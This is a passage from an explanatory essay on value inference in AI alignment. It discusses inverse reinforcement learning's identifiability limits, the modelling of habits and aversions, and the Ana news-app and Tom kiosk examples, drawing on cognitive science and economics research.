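Revaluation tests, response times and brain recordings provide this kind of evidence about Ana. Suppose they show that a cached value produces the tap on the train. That would rule out the indifferent planner as a description of how her mind works, since something in her does store and compare values. But it would not show whether the cached value belongs in H or in R₂, or whether the output of the system that produced the tap deserves weight.

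To decide which system to trust, the designer needs a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what counts as a mistake or as a value. The designer cannot get this premise from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot imply what ought to be the case without a further premise.

One such assumption might be that an action is a mistake if the person keeps doing it after they stop valuing its outcome. A revaluation test would then be decisive. If Ana opens the app as often as before once the news no longer interests her, the push to open it belongs in the planner. Another designer might assume that relief from boredom counts however it comes about. Given the same test result, the habit could then still serve something Ana values.

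Normative assumptions are needed even when the rewards are known. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. Every number is known, but someone still has to decide whether the earlier or the later evaluation counts. The paper also proves that for people who discount this way, behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

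### What later methods assume

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data rather than assume a rational or noisily rational one. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add other assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's rewards on some of the tasks.

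They tested the idea on simulated agents moving around small grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and they used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

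On average, the method that was given some rewards collected about 90 per cent, and the one that assumed near-optimal behaviour collected about 86 per cent. The same network collected 80 per cent when it assumed noisy rationality and 67 per cent when it assumed perfect rationality, so learning the planner helped. But the network was itself an imperfect planner. For agents that planned perfectly, the two learning methods collected about 87 and 86 per cent, while an exact model of the agent collected 98 per cent.

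The researchers also ran a version without the near-optimal starting point. The rewards it inferred were almost useless and collected about 3 per cent. Yet on new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version was the best at predicting what a perfect planner would do. It predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly, against 64 per cent for the version with the starting point. An assistant that had learned about Ana this way might predict her actions very well in unfamiliar places while being almost completely wrong about what she values.

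These results come from simulations, where the researchers could check the inferred rewards against the true ones. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, and Shah and colleagues suggest that people probably have different biases in different tasks. If Ana acts from habit on the train but deliberates at home, a method that assumes one fixed planner may attribute the difference in her behaviour to her values.

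*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still finding out what they like. It first assumes that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then track the person's best action by guessing that it is whatever they did last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is than the alternatives. Under the stronger assumption that the person is noisily rational and their own estimates converge on the true rewards, the observer can also recover the sizes of the rewards, once the scale is fixed. Under both assumptions, practice brings behaviour closer to values. If Ana fits the first assumption and still opens the app after years of commuting, the observer will conclude that the app is best for her. A habit that has stopped responding to its results violates the assumption, and the observer cannot detect this from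 her choices.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from several people who all behave imperfectly. Someone declares an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and the method rules out every reward function under which that person would exceed the limit. The set of remaining reward functions can shrink but never grow as more people are added. If the people vary enough, it can come close to the right set even when none of them behaves nearly optimally.

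The guarantee depends on the declared limits being correct. A limit too strict for Ana's train journeys would rule out reward functions on which the app is a serious mistake, even if one of them is correct. To set the limit, someone has to judge in advance how bad her habit could be. A reward function that scores everything equally also satisfies every limit, since nobody can score below the best possible under it. Kim and colleagues therefore need another rule for choosing among the remaining functions.

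### How small errors affect the inferred reward

If a designer has to assume something about the planner, a nearly correct assumption might still give nearly correct values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines when it does. It proves that an observer who assumes noisy rationality is sure to identify the best actions only if the person's best action in each situation is also the one they take most often. Someone can make many mistakes and still meet this condition. Ana fails it if the novel is better for her on the train, because she opens the app on 88 per cent of trips. A strong habit may therefore mislead the standard method in a way that scattered errors do not.

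Recovering the right order of all possible policies is harder than recovering only the best one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can then afford to be wrong only about the reliability parameter β. If the observer assumes β = 2 when it is really 1, every inferred difference in value is half as large, but the order stays the same. If the observer instead assumes perfect rationality, any error can change which policies look best.

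Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large errors in the inferred reward function can become. Their distance between reward functions ranges from 0, when two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1. For a wide class of models, including noisy rationality, they found pairs of reward functions that are almost as far apart as possible yet produce almost identical behaviour. For example, with β = 1, a person who values A over B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, compared with 49.75 per cent for a person who values B over A by 0.01, so a tiny error in the observed shares is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

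Skalse and Abate also proved that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor, or in the observer's beliefs about where actions lead, rules out any guarantee of reasonable accuracy. These worst-case results show that large errors are possible, but not that they are common. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might remove some of the bad cases. This would help only if the restricted set still contained the person's true reward function. More realistic models of people would also reduce the errors, though *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic model will ever be free of them.

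### How people read each other's values

People infer each other's values every day, often from very little behaviour, which may seem to refute the argument. Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work, and hardly anyone would conclude that the student enjoys losing sleep or doesn't care about the deadline.

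Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too. If people agree about the student, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, such as that people dislike exhaustion and are often too optimistic about deadlines. People apply these assumptions so easily that they can mistake them for part of the evidence. Writing them down precisely enough for a program is much harder, just as recognising a face is easy for people but hard to describe as a set of rules.

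Everyday success is therefore good evidence that workable normative assumptions exist, but not that behaviour is enough without them. A program might learn some of these assumptions from human judgements, though people's judgements sometimes differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

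Asking Ana directly does not avoid the problem, because what she says is also behaviour. The assistant would need a reason to trust her Sunday remarks over her Monday taps, and people's statements about their own values can change with even the order of the questions. Her friends might disagree too, since one may think she wastes her journeys on the news and another that she deserves half an hour without having to improve herself. A program trained on judgements like these would learn a clear answer about the student's deadline but a divided one about Ana's app.

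## Should habits be treated as noise?

Random error is a poor description of how habits affect a record of choices, and a method that relies on it can get a person's preferences backwards. A designer who doesn't want to take sides between Ana's friends could still treat her habit as noise, meaning error that carries no information about what she values. The standard method would hardly need to change, because noisy rationality already allows for errors. Some recent psychology also supports part of this idea by suggesting that habits store no value.

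### Habits without stored values

So far, a habit has meant a cached value. *Habits without values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) returns to an older view. In its model, a habit is a direct link between a situation and an action, and the link gets stronger each time the person takes that action in that situation, whatever the result. The model reproduces the finding that well-trained animals keep working for food they no longer want. It also explains why they carry on when the food no longer depends on what they do, and why people in repeated-choice experiments tend to stick with their earlier choices.

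Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a simulation of such a habit in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. At first, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the chances swap. The goal-directed system, which tracks value, soon favours B. The habit system keeps favouring A long after the swap, until the simulated animal has consistently chosen B for some time.

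In the brain, habits and goal-directed behaviour depend on circuits that researchers can separate fairly cleanly, but signals for cached values and for planning largely overlap, mostly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour. Partly for this reason, Miller and colleagues suggest that cached values and planning belong to one system that evaluates actions, and that habit is separate.

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) provides the most detailed human evidence, analysing seven datasets with 594 people. In most of the experiments, participants saw pictures one at a time and learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each. Each block contained two to six pictures, each shown 10 to 15 times. People can hold two or three answers in working memory, the short-term store for information in current use, but with six pictures they have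 to rely more on a slower kind of learning.

If that slower learning stored values, each wrong answer would make the same mistake less likely. Collins therefore looked only at errors and checked whether people had made each one before. With few pictures, they avoided their old mistakes and made new ones. In four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks, their errors no longer depended on which mistakes they had already made. In two datasets, people's errors late in learning were more often ones they had repeated.

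The model that fitted best combines working memory with a process that strengthens whatever the person did. The two rules below show how this process differs from a cached value. Here α is the learning rate, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

cached value: Q becomes Q + α(r − Q)

habit strength: H becomes H + α(1 − H)

Suppose the cached value and the habit strength for a wrong key both start at 0.33, and α is 0.1. After ten presses of that key, the cached value has fallen to 0.12 and the habit strength has risen to 0.77.

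On its own, this habit process performs no better than chance. Collins simulated a choice between two options and found that the habit process did much better when a simple memory of recent results also influenced the choices. Memory steered the simulated person towards the better option, and the habit process copied those choices. The habit process ended up with preferences much like those of a system that learns values, which may be why researchers had mistaken one for the other.

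Other experiments support a role for repetition. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of the reward it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits were largely unrelated to the usual value-based measures. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found that people learned habitual action sequences through repetition alone. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, goal-directed control had less influence as people repeated their behaviour.

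In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, however, more repetition did not make people respond more habitually when outcomes changed in value, although they reported that their responses felt more automatic. One possible reason is that strong habits take weeks or months to form. This is also a reason for caution about Collins's results, because those habits formed within a single block of an experiment. Collins allows that value learning may contribute more in other tasks. A model with all three processes could also reproduce the pattern of errors, though it fitted less well overall. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* concludes that people's choices depend on memories of both past rewards and past choices over several timescales. The evidence that repetition alone can strengthen a response is fairly good,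 but it does not show that everyday habits store only a record of repetition.

Even a habit that stores no value can be evidence of what someone values. Miller and colleagues point out that their habit system learns from all past actions, including those that the goal-directed system chose. Ana's habit of checking the news every morning may have formed because she deliberately checked it each day during an election year, or because the app kept sending her notifications. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *You can train the brain to form good habits through repetition* (2019) concludes that people can build good habits by repeating an action until it sticks. The same process would build bad ones, so an observer has to ask what led to the early repetitions.

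### Why random error is the wrong description

Suppose Tom buys either a pastry (A) or fruit (B) every morning from the kiosk at his station. To allow for habit, an observer can add a term to the formula for noisy rationality:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β(R_A − R_B) + κ(H_A − H_B)

R is the reward for each option, H is the strength of the habit of choosing it in that situation, and κ sets how strongly habit affects choice. Adding the two influences has some support. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single process combining habit and goal values explains conflicts between them more simply than a central unit that selects which system controls behaviour.

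Fruit is better for Tom by 1 unit, so R_A − R_B is −1. But he has bought the pastry on about nine mornings out of ten, so the habit strengths are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. With β = 1 and κ = 3, the total is −1 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.4, and Tom buys the pastry 80 per cent of the time. An observer who leaves out the habit term will infer that the pastry is worth 1.4 units more to him than the fruit, when it is worth 1 unit less.

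More data makes the observer more confident in this wrong estimate. The true difference in reward is −1, but if the habit stays at the same strength, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.9 to 1.9 after 100 mornings and 1.3 to 1.5 after 2,500.

Random error could not have produced Tom's record. If he preferred fruit by 1 unit and had no habit, he would buy the pastry 27 per cent of the time at β = 1. Lowering β would make his choices more random and raise that share towards 50 per cent, but never past it. Habit errors don't average out, because they all push him towards what he did before.

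Habit also exaggerates real preferences. Suppose Tom starts using a new kiosk where he has no habit, and habit strength tracks the share of recent mornings on which he chose each item. At first he buys the pastry 27 per cent of the time and fruit the rest. Because he buys fruit more often, he develops a habit of buying it, and the habit and the purchases then reinforce each other. On average he ends up buying the pastry about 2 per cent of the time, and an observer who ignores habit infers a value difference of −3.9 between the pastry and the fruit instead of −1.

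If habit is stronger still, a person's history can permanently determine what they do. With κ = 5, Tom ends up choosing pastries about 98 per cent of the time if he starts with the old pastry habit, but less than 1 per cent of the time if he starts with no habit, even though his rewards are the same in both cases. At κ = 3, the pastry habit would slowly wear off, because each morning with fruit weakens it a little.

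A change of context can separate habit from reward. At a hotel breakfast in another city, Tom has no habit, so only the reward term remains and he takes the pastry 27 per cent of the time. The total has dropped from 1.4 to −1, so habit was adding 2.4 at the station. The observer has to watch him on the first few mornings, before a new habit forms. The comparison also assumes that a pastry is worth the same to Tom at the hotel as at the station. It follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that his behaviour cannot establish this.

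Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how much a wrong description of a person worsens inferences about their values. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. In one set of tests, an observer watched their behaviour and tried to identify the true reward function among 64 possibilities. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

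They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their values than a rational one, provided the observer models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they cared about, while drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Watching the short-sighted drivers removed about half of the uncertainty about which of four possible reward functions was correct. Watching the others removed almost none.

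Tom's case works in a similar way, although Chan and colleagues did not test habits. If he liked pastries and fruit equally, his habit alone would make him buy the pastry about 92 per cent of the time. An observer who knows how strong the habit is can therefore see that 80 per cent is surprisingly low and that Tom probably prefers fruit.

### Habits as evidence of past reward

Reward may still determine which actions become habits. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, people repeat actions that were often rewarded in a situation, and later the situation triggers the response without the goal. If the habit also has a cached value, that value is evidence of past reward, though it may be out of date.

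Suppose Ana's cached value for opening the news app on the train is 10, because the app used to be very good. It has since got worse and is now worth 2, while a novel is worth 5. She picks whichever option has the higher cached value, and her learning rate is 0.1. After n disappointing trips, the cached value of the app is

2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

After nine trips it is 5.1, so she opens the app a tenth time. After ten it is 4.8, and she switches to the novel. By then she has made the worse choice out of habit on ten trips and lost 3 units on each. An observer who saw only those trips would wrongly conclude that she preferred the app, though that conclusion would have been correct the year before.

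A cached value that is too low can last much longer than one that is too high. Suppose Ana has read three dull novels and her cached value for reading has fallen to 1, although a good novel would now be worth 8. If the app is worth 2, she will keep choosing it and never find out. She learns more about the app each time she opens it, but nothing about novels while she avoids them. If her cached values still update with experience, her regular use of the app is therefore better evidence about the app than her neglect of novels is about novels.

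*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* offers a method for inferring the rewards of a person whose estimates are still improving. The method counts how often the person has chosen each option over the whole record and converts each option's share of the choices into an estimate of its reward. Early mistakes remain in the count, but later choices dilute them if the person's errors shrink fast enough. When the person's total error grows only with the square root of the number of choices, a hundred times as much data cuts the observer's average error to roughly a tenth.

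A cached value that keeps updating can meet this condition. Ana's estimate of the app is wrong by 8 at first, and each further try removes a tenth of the error, so the errors over all her tries add up to no more than 80. If the habit has stopped updating, her estimate stays wrong by 8, so the errors add up to 800 after 100 trips and the average never falls. More data will help the observer learn what her habit is, but not what the app is worth to her.

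Very regular behaviour weakens the method even when the person is learning properly. The paper proves an upper limit on the observer's error that is inversely proportional to the share of the rarest option. If Ana's novels drop from 20 per cent of trips to 2 per cent, that limit becomes about ten times higher. The paper uses the extreme case, someone who always picks the same option, to prove that the sizes of the rewards can be unrecoverable. If Ana opens the app on every trip, she may care about nothing else, or she may like every option equally. If her habit no longer changes with experience, she may even be better off with the novel.

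### Information that deliberation lacks

In these examples, deliberation had the better answer and habit was slower to reach it. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that habit can also have the better answer. People rationalize when they act first and then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. They often go on to adopt them. Cushman thinks this can pass useful information from habits, instincts and social norms to conscious reasoning, although psychologists usually regard it as an error.

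Someone may recoil from a snake by instinct without knowing that many snakes are venomous. If she explains her reaction by deciding that snakes are dangerous, she gains a true belief. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman who follows the custom and concludes that the seafood is dangerous can work out that she shouldn't give it to her baby either. Cushman compares this reasoning to inverse reinforcement learning.

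Cushman admits that habits are a harder case than instincts. The same experiences and rewards shape both a person's habits and her reasoning, so it isn't obvious what the habits could add. Someone who switches on the light whenever she enters a room, for example, also knows what the switch does. Cushman replies that people forget some things and never notice others. A person may remember that she disliked a restaurant long after she has forgotten the meal. Her reluctance to go back is then the only trace of a bad experience, and if she overrules it after deliberating, she loses that information.

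The argument works only if evolution, reward and culture have shaped these influences to be useful. Cushman ultimately judges usefulness by biological fitness, which limits how far the argument applies to reward inference, because an instinct can promote survival or reproduction and still conflict with what a person wants from life. Cushman also calls the resulting beliefs and desires a "useful fiction", because they did not cause the action. An assistant that infers such a desire may give good advice, but it hasn't discovered a value that the person already held.

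Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) object in a published reply, *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, that rationalization would count habits too many times. They imagine a man who walks his dog along the road instead of the river, partly out of habit. He explains this to himself as a slight fear of the river. The next day he has both the old habit and the new fear, so his reluctance is stronger than the fear alone would explain, and he decides that he must be more afraid than he thought. If the habit adds 2 units of reluctance and he attributes all of his reluctance to fear each day, his fear rises from 0 to 2, then 4, then 6, and eventually he is terrified of the river without having learned anything about it.

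Stanford and colleagues also object that rationalization can make beliefs less accurate. In their own research, people thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent was at work, although the child's circumstances were the same. They suggest that rationalization mainly makes people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners in cooperation.

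The objection about counting is a serious problem for anyone who forgets that the habit exists. A person who remembers it, or a program with a separate habit term, can explain the reluctance without assuming more fear each day. The objection about accuracy shows that rationalization sometimes misleads people, but Cushman accepts this and claims only that it helps on average. Neither side measures how often a habit contains something that deliberation has lost, which an assistant would need to know before deciding how much weight to give a habit.

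Rationalization also affects what the assistant can learn by asking. Cushman describes an experiment in which researchers tricked people into believing they had made an unconscious choice between holidays in Thailand and Greece. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. In the same way, Ana may open the app out of habit and conclude that she cares about current affairs. If she then tells her assistant so, the assistant should not treat her statement and her taps as two independent pieces of evidence.

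### When past choices change present enjoyment

Economists have another explanation for repetition. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that past consumption of a good can change how much a person enjoys more of it now. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock, which fades over time. A larger stock makes the next dose more rewarding, but if the good is harmful, it also lowers the person's overall wellbeing. The person foresees these effects and chooses the best plan. Ana may enjoy today's headlines more because she has followed the stories all week, in which case her habit has changed the reward itself.

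In an example with invented numbers, each trip Ana spends on the app adds 1 to her stock, and a fifth of the stock fades between trips, so her stock settles at 5 if she always uses the app. The app gives her a benefit of 1 plus half the stock, and a novel gives her a benefit of 3. The stock also reduces her benefit on every trip by a fifth of its size, whatever she reads, perhaps because following the news makes her anxious.

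With a stock of 5, the app gives her 3.5 minus a penalty of 1, or 2.5. A novel would give her only 2, so the app is better on today's trip. But if she keeps reading novels, the stock fades and each trip eventually gives her 3. She does worse than with the app for four trips and better from then on. Whether she should switch depends on how much she cares about later trips. On these numbers, staying with the app for good is better only if her discount factor is below about 0.83 per trip, so that a trip ten journeys away counts for less than a sixth as much as today's.

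As with the two earlier accounts of the news app, Ana's choices at one moment may not distinguish this explanation from habit. Her reaction to information about the future could help. Suppose the publisher announces that the app will become expensive next month. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person starts to cut back now, because a large stock of past use will be less useful when using the app costs more. A habit that only copies past actions would not respond to the announcement.

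Becker and Murphy's explanation accounts for present enjoyment, which is ignored when habits are treated as noise. If Ana gives up the app, she does lose something for a while. But almost any habit can look reasonable under the model if we assume that the person is impatient enough. A discount factor of 0.83 per trip would be hard to believe of someone who saves for a pension, and that mismatch would be a reason to look for another explanation.

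### How much behaviour is habitual?

A designer who leaves habits out of the record could lose a lot. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) describes research by Amanda Rebar and colleagues that suggests habits are very common. Six times a day for a week, the researchers asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing and whether they had started it out of habit or intentionally. People had started 65 per cent of the behaviours out of habit, and 46 per cent of all behaviours were both habitual and in line with what the person intended.

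A designer who discarded every habit would lose about two-thirds of the record. About seven in ten habitual behaviours matched the person's intentions, so most of the discarded behaviour would agree with what people said they wanted. The habits that did not match an intention made up 19 per cent of all behaviours, and these are the most likely to mislead an observer.

The figures are self-reported, and Cushman's argument gives a reason to be careful with them. Someone who notices herself making tea may decide that she intended to. But Miller and colleagues would also expect habits and intentions to overlap if habits copy earlier deliberate choices. The University of Surrey suggests that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt habits that conflict with them. Without other evidence, an assistant should therefore expect a person's habits to agree with their intentions.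 Ana's news app habit is an exception, because she has said she would rather read novels.

### What this means for Ana's news app

If repetition alone built Ana's habit, her train journeys show how often she has opened the app but reveal very little about whether she values it today. Her assistant should try to find out why she started using it, and give more weight to what she does in places where she has no routine. The assistant would have good reason to offer her the novel.

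If the habit is a cached value, the assistant should find out whether the app has changed. If the app got worse recently, a habit that still updates will correct itself within a couple of weeks. Her low opinion of novels may need more help, because it can't improve until she reads a good one. By Cushman's argument, she may also get something from the app that she has forgotten or never noticed, such as being able to join conversations at work, so the assistant should look for such benefits before steering her away from it. If following the news has made the news more enjoyable, the assistant should count her enjoyment as real and expect her to miss the news for a while.

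At home on Sunday, Ana opens the app only 12 per cent of the time. A taste for the news would not depend on where she was, so an acquired taste can't be the whole explanation unless it is a taste for reading the news on trains. A habit tied to the train fits better, whether or not it stores a value. So does the possibility that short articles suit a noisy carriage.

The assistant could suggest that she try novels on the train for two weeks, or about 20 trips. If habit strength moves a tenth of the way towards each new choice, her app habit would fall from 0.9 to about 0.1, and her reading habit would become the stronger one. If she then went back to the app, the assistant would have much better evidence that she values it on the train, because she would be acting against her new habit. If she stayed with the novels, the assistant would learn less, because habit would by then favour them.

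## Should aversions be treated as constraints?

Ana's news app habit took years of commuting to build, but she needed no practice to shrink from her clinic's emails. Her assistant could treat that aversion as a constraint, which would rule out confronting her with the emails however much good it would do. Most people would want an assistant to treat a refusal to hurt someone as a constraint, but few would want it to do the same with a fear of opening emails. The two look alike in a record of behaviour because in both cases the person never does the thing.

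### When automatic responses work against a person's aims

Some of the clearest evidence about Pavlovian control involves attraction rather than aversion. When a key lights up just before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, even though the food comes whether they peck or not. Williams and Williams then changed the rule so that a peck cancelled the food. The pigeons pecked less but did not stop, so they missed food they could have had.

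Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, modelled this conflict. Their simulated bird learns that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. It also learns v, the average reward that follows the light. Its preference for holding back is

(1 − ω) × (Q(hold back) − Q(peck)) − ω × v

The weight of the automatic response is ω, a number between 0 and 1. The usual exponential formula then turns the preference into a probability. The bird ends up holding back almost every time when ω is 0.2, but only about 40 per cent of the time when ω is 0.8. The urge to peck grows with v, so holding back becomes harder as it earns the bird more food.

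In this model the automatic response and the learned one serve the same goal of getting food, but the automatic system can do little more than approach or withdraw. Dayan and colleagues recall Köhler's observation of dogs that saw food on the far side of a curved fence. Dogs released far from the food got it by running round the fence, but those released close to the food ran straight at the fence and got nothing. An aversion may likewise be a crude way of pursuing something the person already values, such as staying safe, and need not reveal a separate value.

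Dayan and colleagues found few direct tests of this kind with threats. Such tests are difficult partly because threats can produce withdrawal, freezing or even attack. When experimenters punished squirrel monkeys for biting a leash, the monkeys tended to bite it more.

Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, tested 47 adults with both rewards and losses. On each trial, participants saw one of four abstract pictures, then a circle on one side of the screen, and could press the button for that side or do nothing. Pressing was correct for two of the pictures, and doing nothing was correct for the other two. Within each pair, one picture offered a chance to win £1 and the other carried a risk of losing £1. Participants had to learn this by trial and error over 240 trials, 60 for each picture. The correct response brought the better result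 80 per cent of the time, and the wrong one 20 per cent.

People were better at learning to press when the aim was to win than when it was to avoid a loss. They were also better at learning not to press when the aim was to avoid a loss than when it was to win. Only 26 of the 47 people met the standard for having learned all four pictures, which included getting 80 per cent right in the second half of the task.

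The best-fitting model adds a term to the value of pressing that is proportional to what the person expects from the picture. When the picture calls for a press to avoid a loss, even someone who always presses loses £1 on a fifth of the trials, so the picture has an expected value of −£0.20, which lowers the value of pressing. The expected value is −£0.80 for someone who never presses, so the inhibition is four times as strong for the people who most need to start pressing.

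In an earlier study, the same group had told people the correct responses and trained them until they were very accurate. The prospect of a win no longer made it harder to do nothing, but the threat of a loss still made it harder to press. So knowing what to do does not always remove the effect of a threat. These experiments used small sums and button presses, and the researchers could call a response wrong only because the task was to earn money. Outside the laboratory, as Dayan and Seymour note, automatic responses can help, hinder or make no difference.

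### Why people recoil from harmful acts

Aversion to hurting others seems a better candidate for a constraint. Cushman (2013) describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend violence. Participants hit an experimenter's "leg" with a hammer, knowing it was a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg, and fired a fake gun at the experimenter's face. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of an aversive reaction, and narrowed more than when they made similar harmless movements or watched someone else perform the same pretend acts.

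Nobody expected an injury. Cushman argues that if participants had merely been reminded of one, watching the act should have had the same effect as performing it. He concludes that people attach negative value to the act separately from its outcome. But performing an act might make an injury easier to imagine than watching it does, which would weaken this argument. Either way, the participants pulled the trigger at the experimenter's request despite a strong bodily aversion, so such a reaction does not show that a person treats the act as forbidden.

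Cushman explains the reaction as a cached value. Children who hit or push people see distress and get punished, so they learn to attach a negative value to hitting and pushing. The value depends on the situation, which is why swinging a hammer at a shin feels bad and swinging it at a nail does not. People who have never shot anyone can still learn to attach a negative value to shooting from watching films or being told what guns do.

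Cushman applies the idea to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one case, a bystander can flip a switch that diverts it towards one worker. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch, but only a small minority approve of pushing the man. The death count is the same in both cases, but pushing people, unlike flipping switches, has a history of bad results. The account predicts that pushing the man with one's hands should seem worse than pushing him with one's buttocks, even with equal force and contact. Cushman left testing this prediction to future research.

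Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) separate feelings about an action from feelings about its outcome. Cushman reports that people in their research rated how upset they would be by acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife, and by sights such as a footballer breaking a leg. Distress at the harmless stabbing strongly predicted refusal to sacrifice one person to save several, even when the tasks were two years apart, while distress at the broken leg predicted it weakly or not at all. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) report that people rely more on cached values when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves.

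Crockett agrees that cached values matter but says the aversive system also plays a separate role. Screams, blood and frightened faces may trigger automatic inhibition, and people expect more of them when an act involves physical contact. People also object more to dropping a man through a trapdoor so that his body stops the trolley than to diverting the trolley onto a track where he happens to be standing, even though flipping a switch kills him in both cases. Crockett uses pruning, in which people drop unpleasant lines of thought, to explain this difference.

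Suppose each life counts for 1, so that saving five and killing one is worth 4, and that pruning halves the weight of the death and of everything that follows from it. On the side track, the rescue doesn't depend on the death, so flipping the switch is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the rescue does depend on the death, so its value is halved too, and flipping the switch is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. On this account, people resist the trapdoor partly because they give too little weight to the lives it would save. Someone who thought about every life involved could still conclude that it is wrong to use a man as a brake.

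New experience or deliberation can retrain a cached aversion, whereas a Pavlovian response tends to last as long as its cue predicts harm. Classifying an aversion as cached or Pavlovian doesn't settle whether it should limit what the person, or the assistant, may do.

### Four readings of a refusal

Suppose someone refuses an act that would bring a benefit b. The refusal has at least four possible readings:

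| Reading of the aversion | Value of the act to the person | When the act would be right for them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Irrelevant, because the act is not allowed | Never |
| Finite cost c | b − c | When b is greater than c |
| Evidence of a danger h with probability p | b − p × h | When b is greater than p × h, which new information can change |
| Obstacle they would rather be rid of | b | Whenever b is positive |

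All four readings can fit the same record. Suppose someone has refused a harmful act at every benefit up to 50. A ban would explain this, and so would the person giving the act a value of −60. A belief that the act has a 30 per cent chance of causing a harm of 200 would also explain it, because the expected harm is 0.3 × 200 = 60. Finally, fear could add a push of 60 against the act, and that push would belong in the planner.

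Now someone offers a benefit of 200. If the aversion subtracts 60 from the act's value, the person would gain 140 by accepting. If it is a ban, they should refuse, even if the benefit were 2,000. At a benefit of 50, the person should refuse on both of these readings, but the other two can favour accepting. On one, the act becomes worth doing if the person learns that the chance of harm is actually 1 per cent, because the expected harm falls to 2. On the other, fear was only an obstacle, and the act was worth doing all along.

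More refusals within the same range barely help to distinguish a cost from a ban. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, a person with a cost of 60 would accept an offer of 50 about once in 22,000 times. A hundred refusals would have a probability of 99.5 per cent if the person has that cost and 100 per cent if they follow a ban. An offer near or above 60 would be more informative, but if the act is seriously harmful, nobody should make the offer just to find out. A hypothetical question is safer, though the observer then has to decide how far to trust the answer.

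### How programs infer constraints

Researchers in inverse constrained reinforcement learning try to infer which actions a person treats as forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that most methods assume the rewards are known, because many combinations of rewards and constraints would fit the same behaviour. Even then, more than one set of constraints can fit what the person does.

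In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) developed an early method for inferring constraints from behaviour. It predicts how a noisily rational person would behave without constraints, finds something the person would often have done but never did, and treats it as forbidden.

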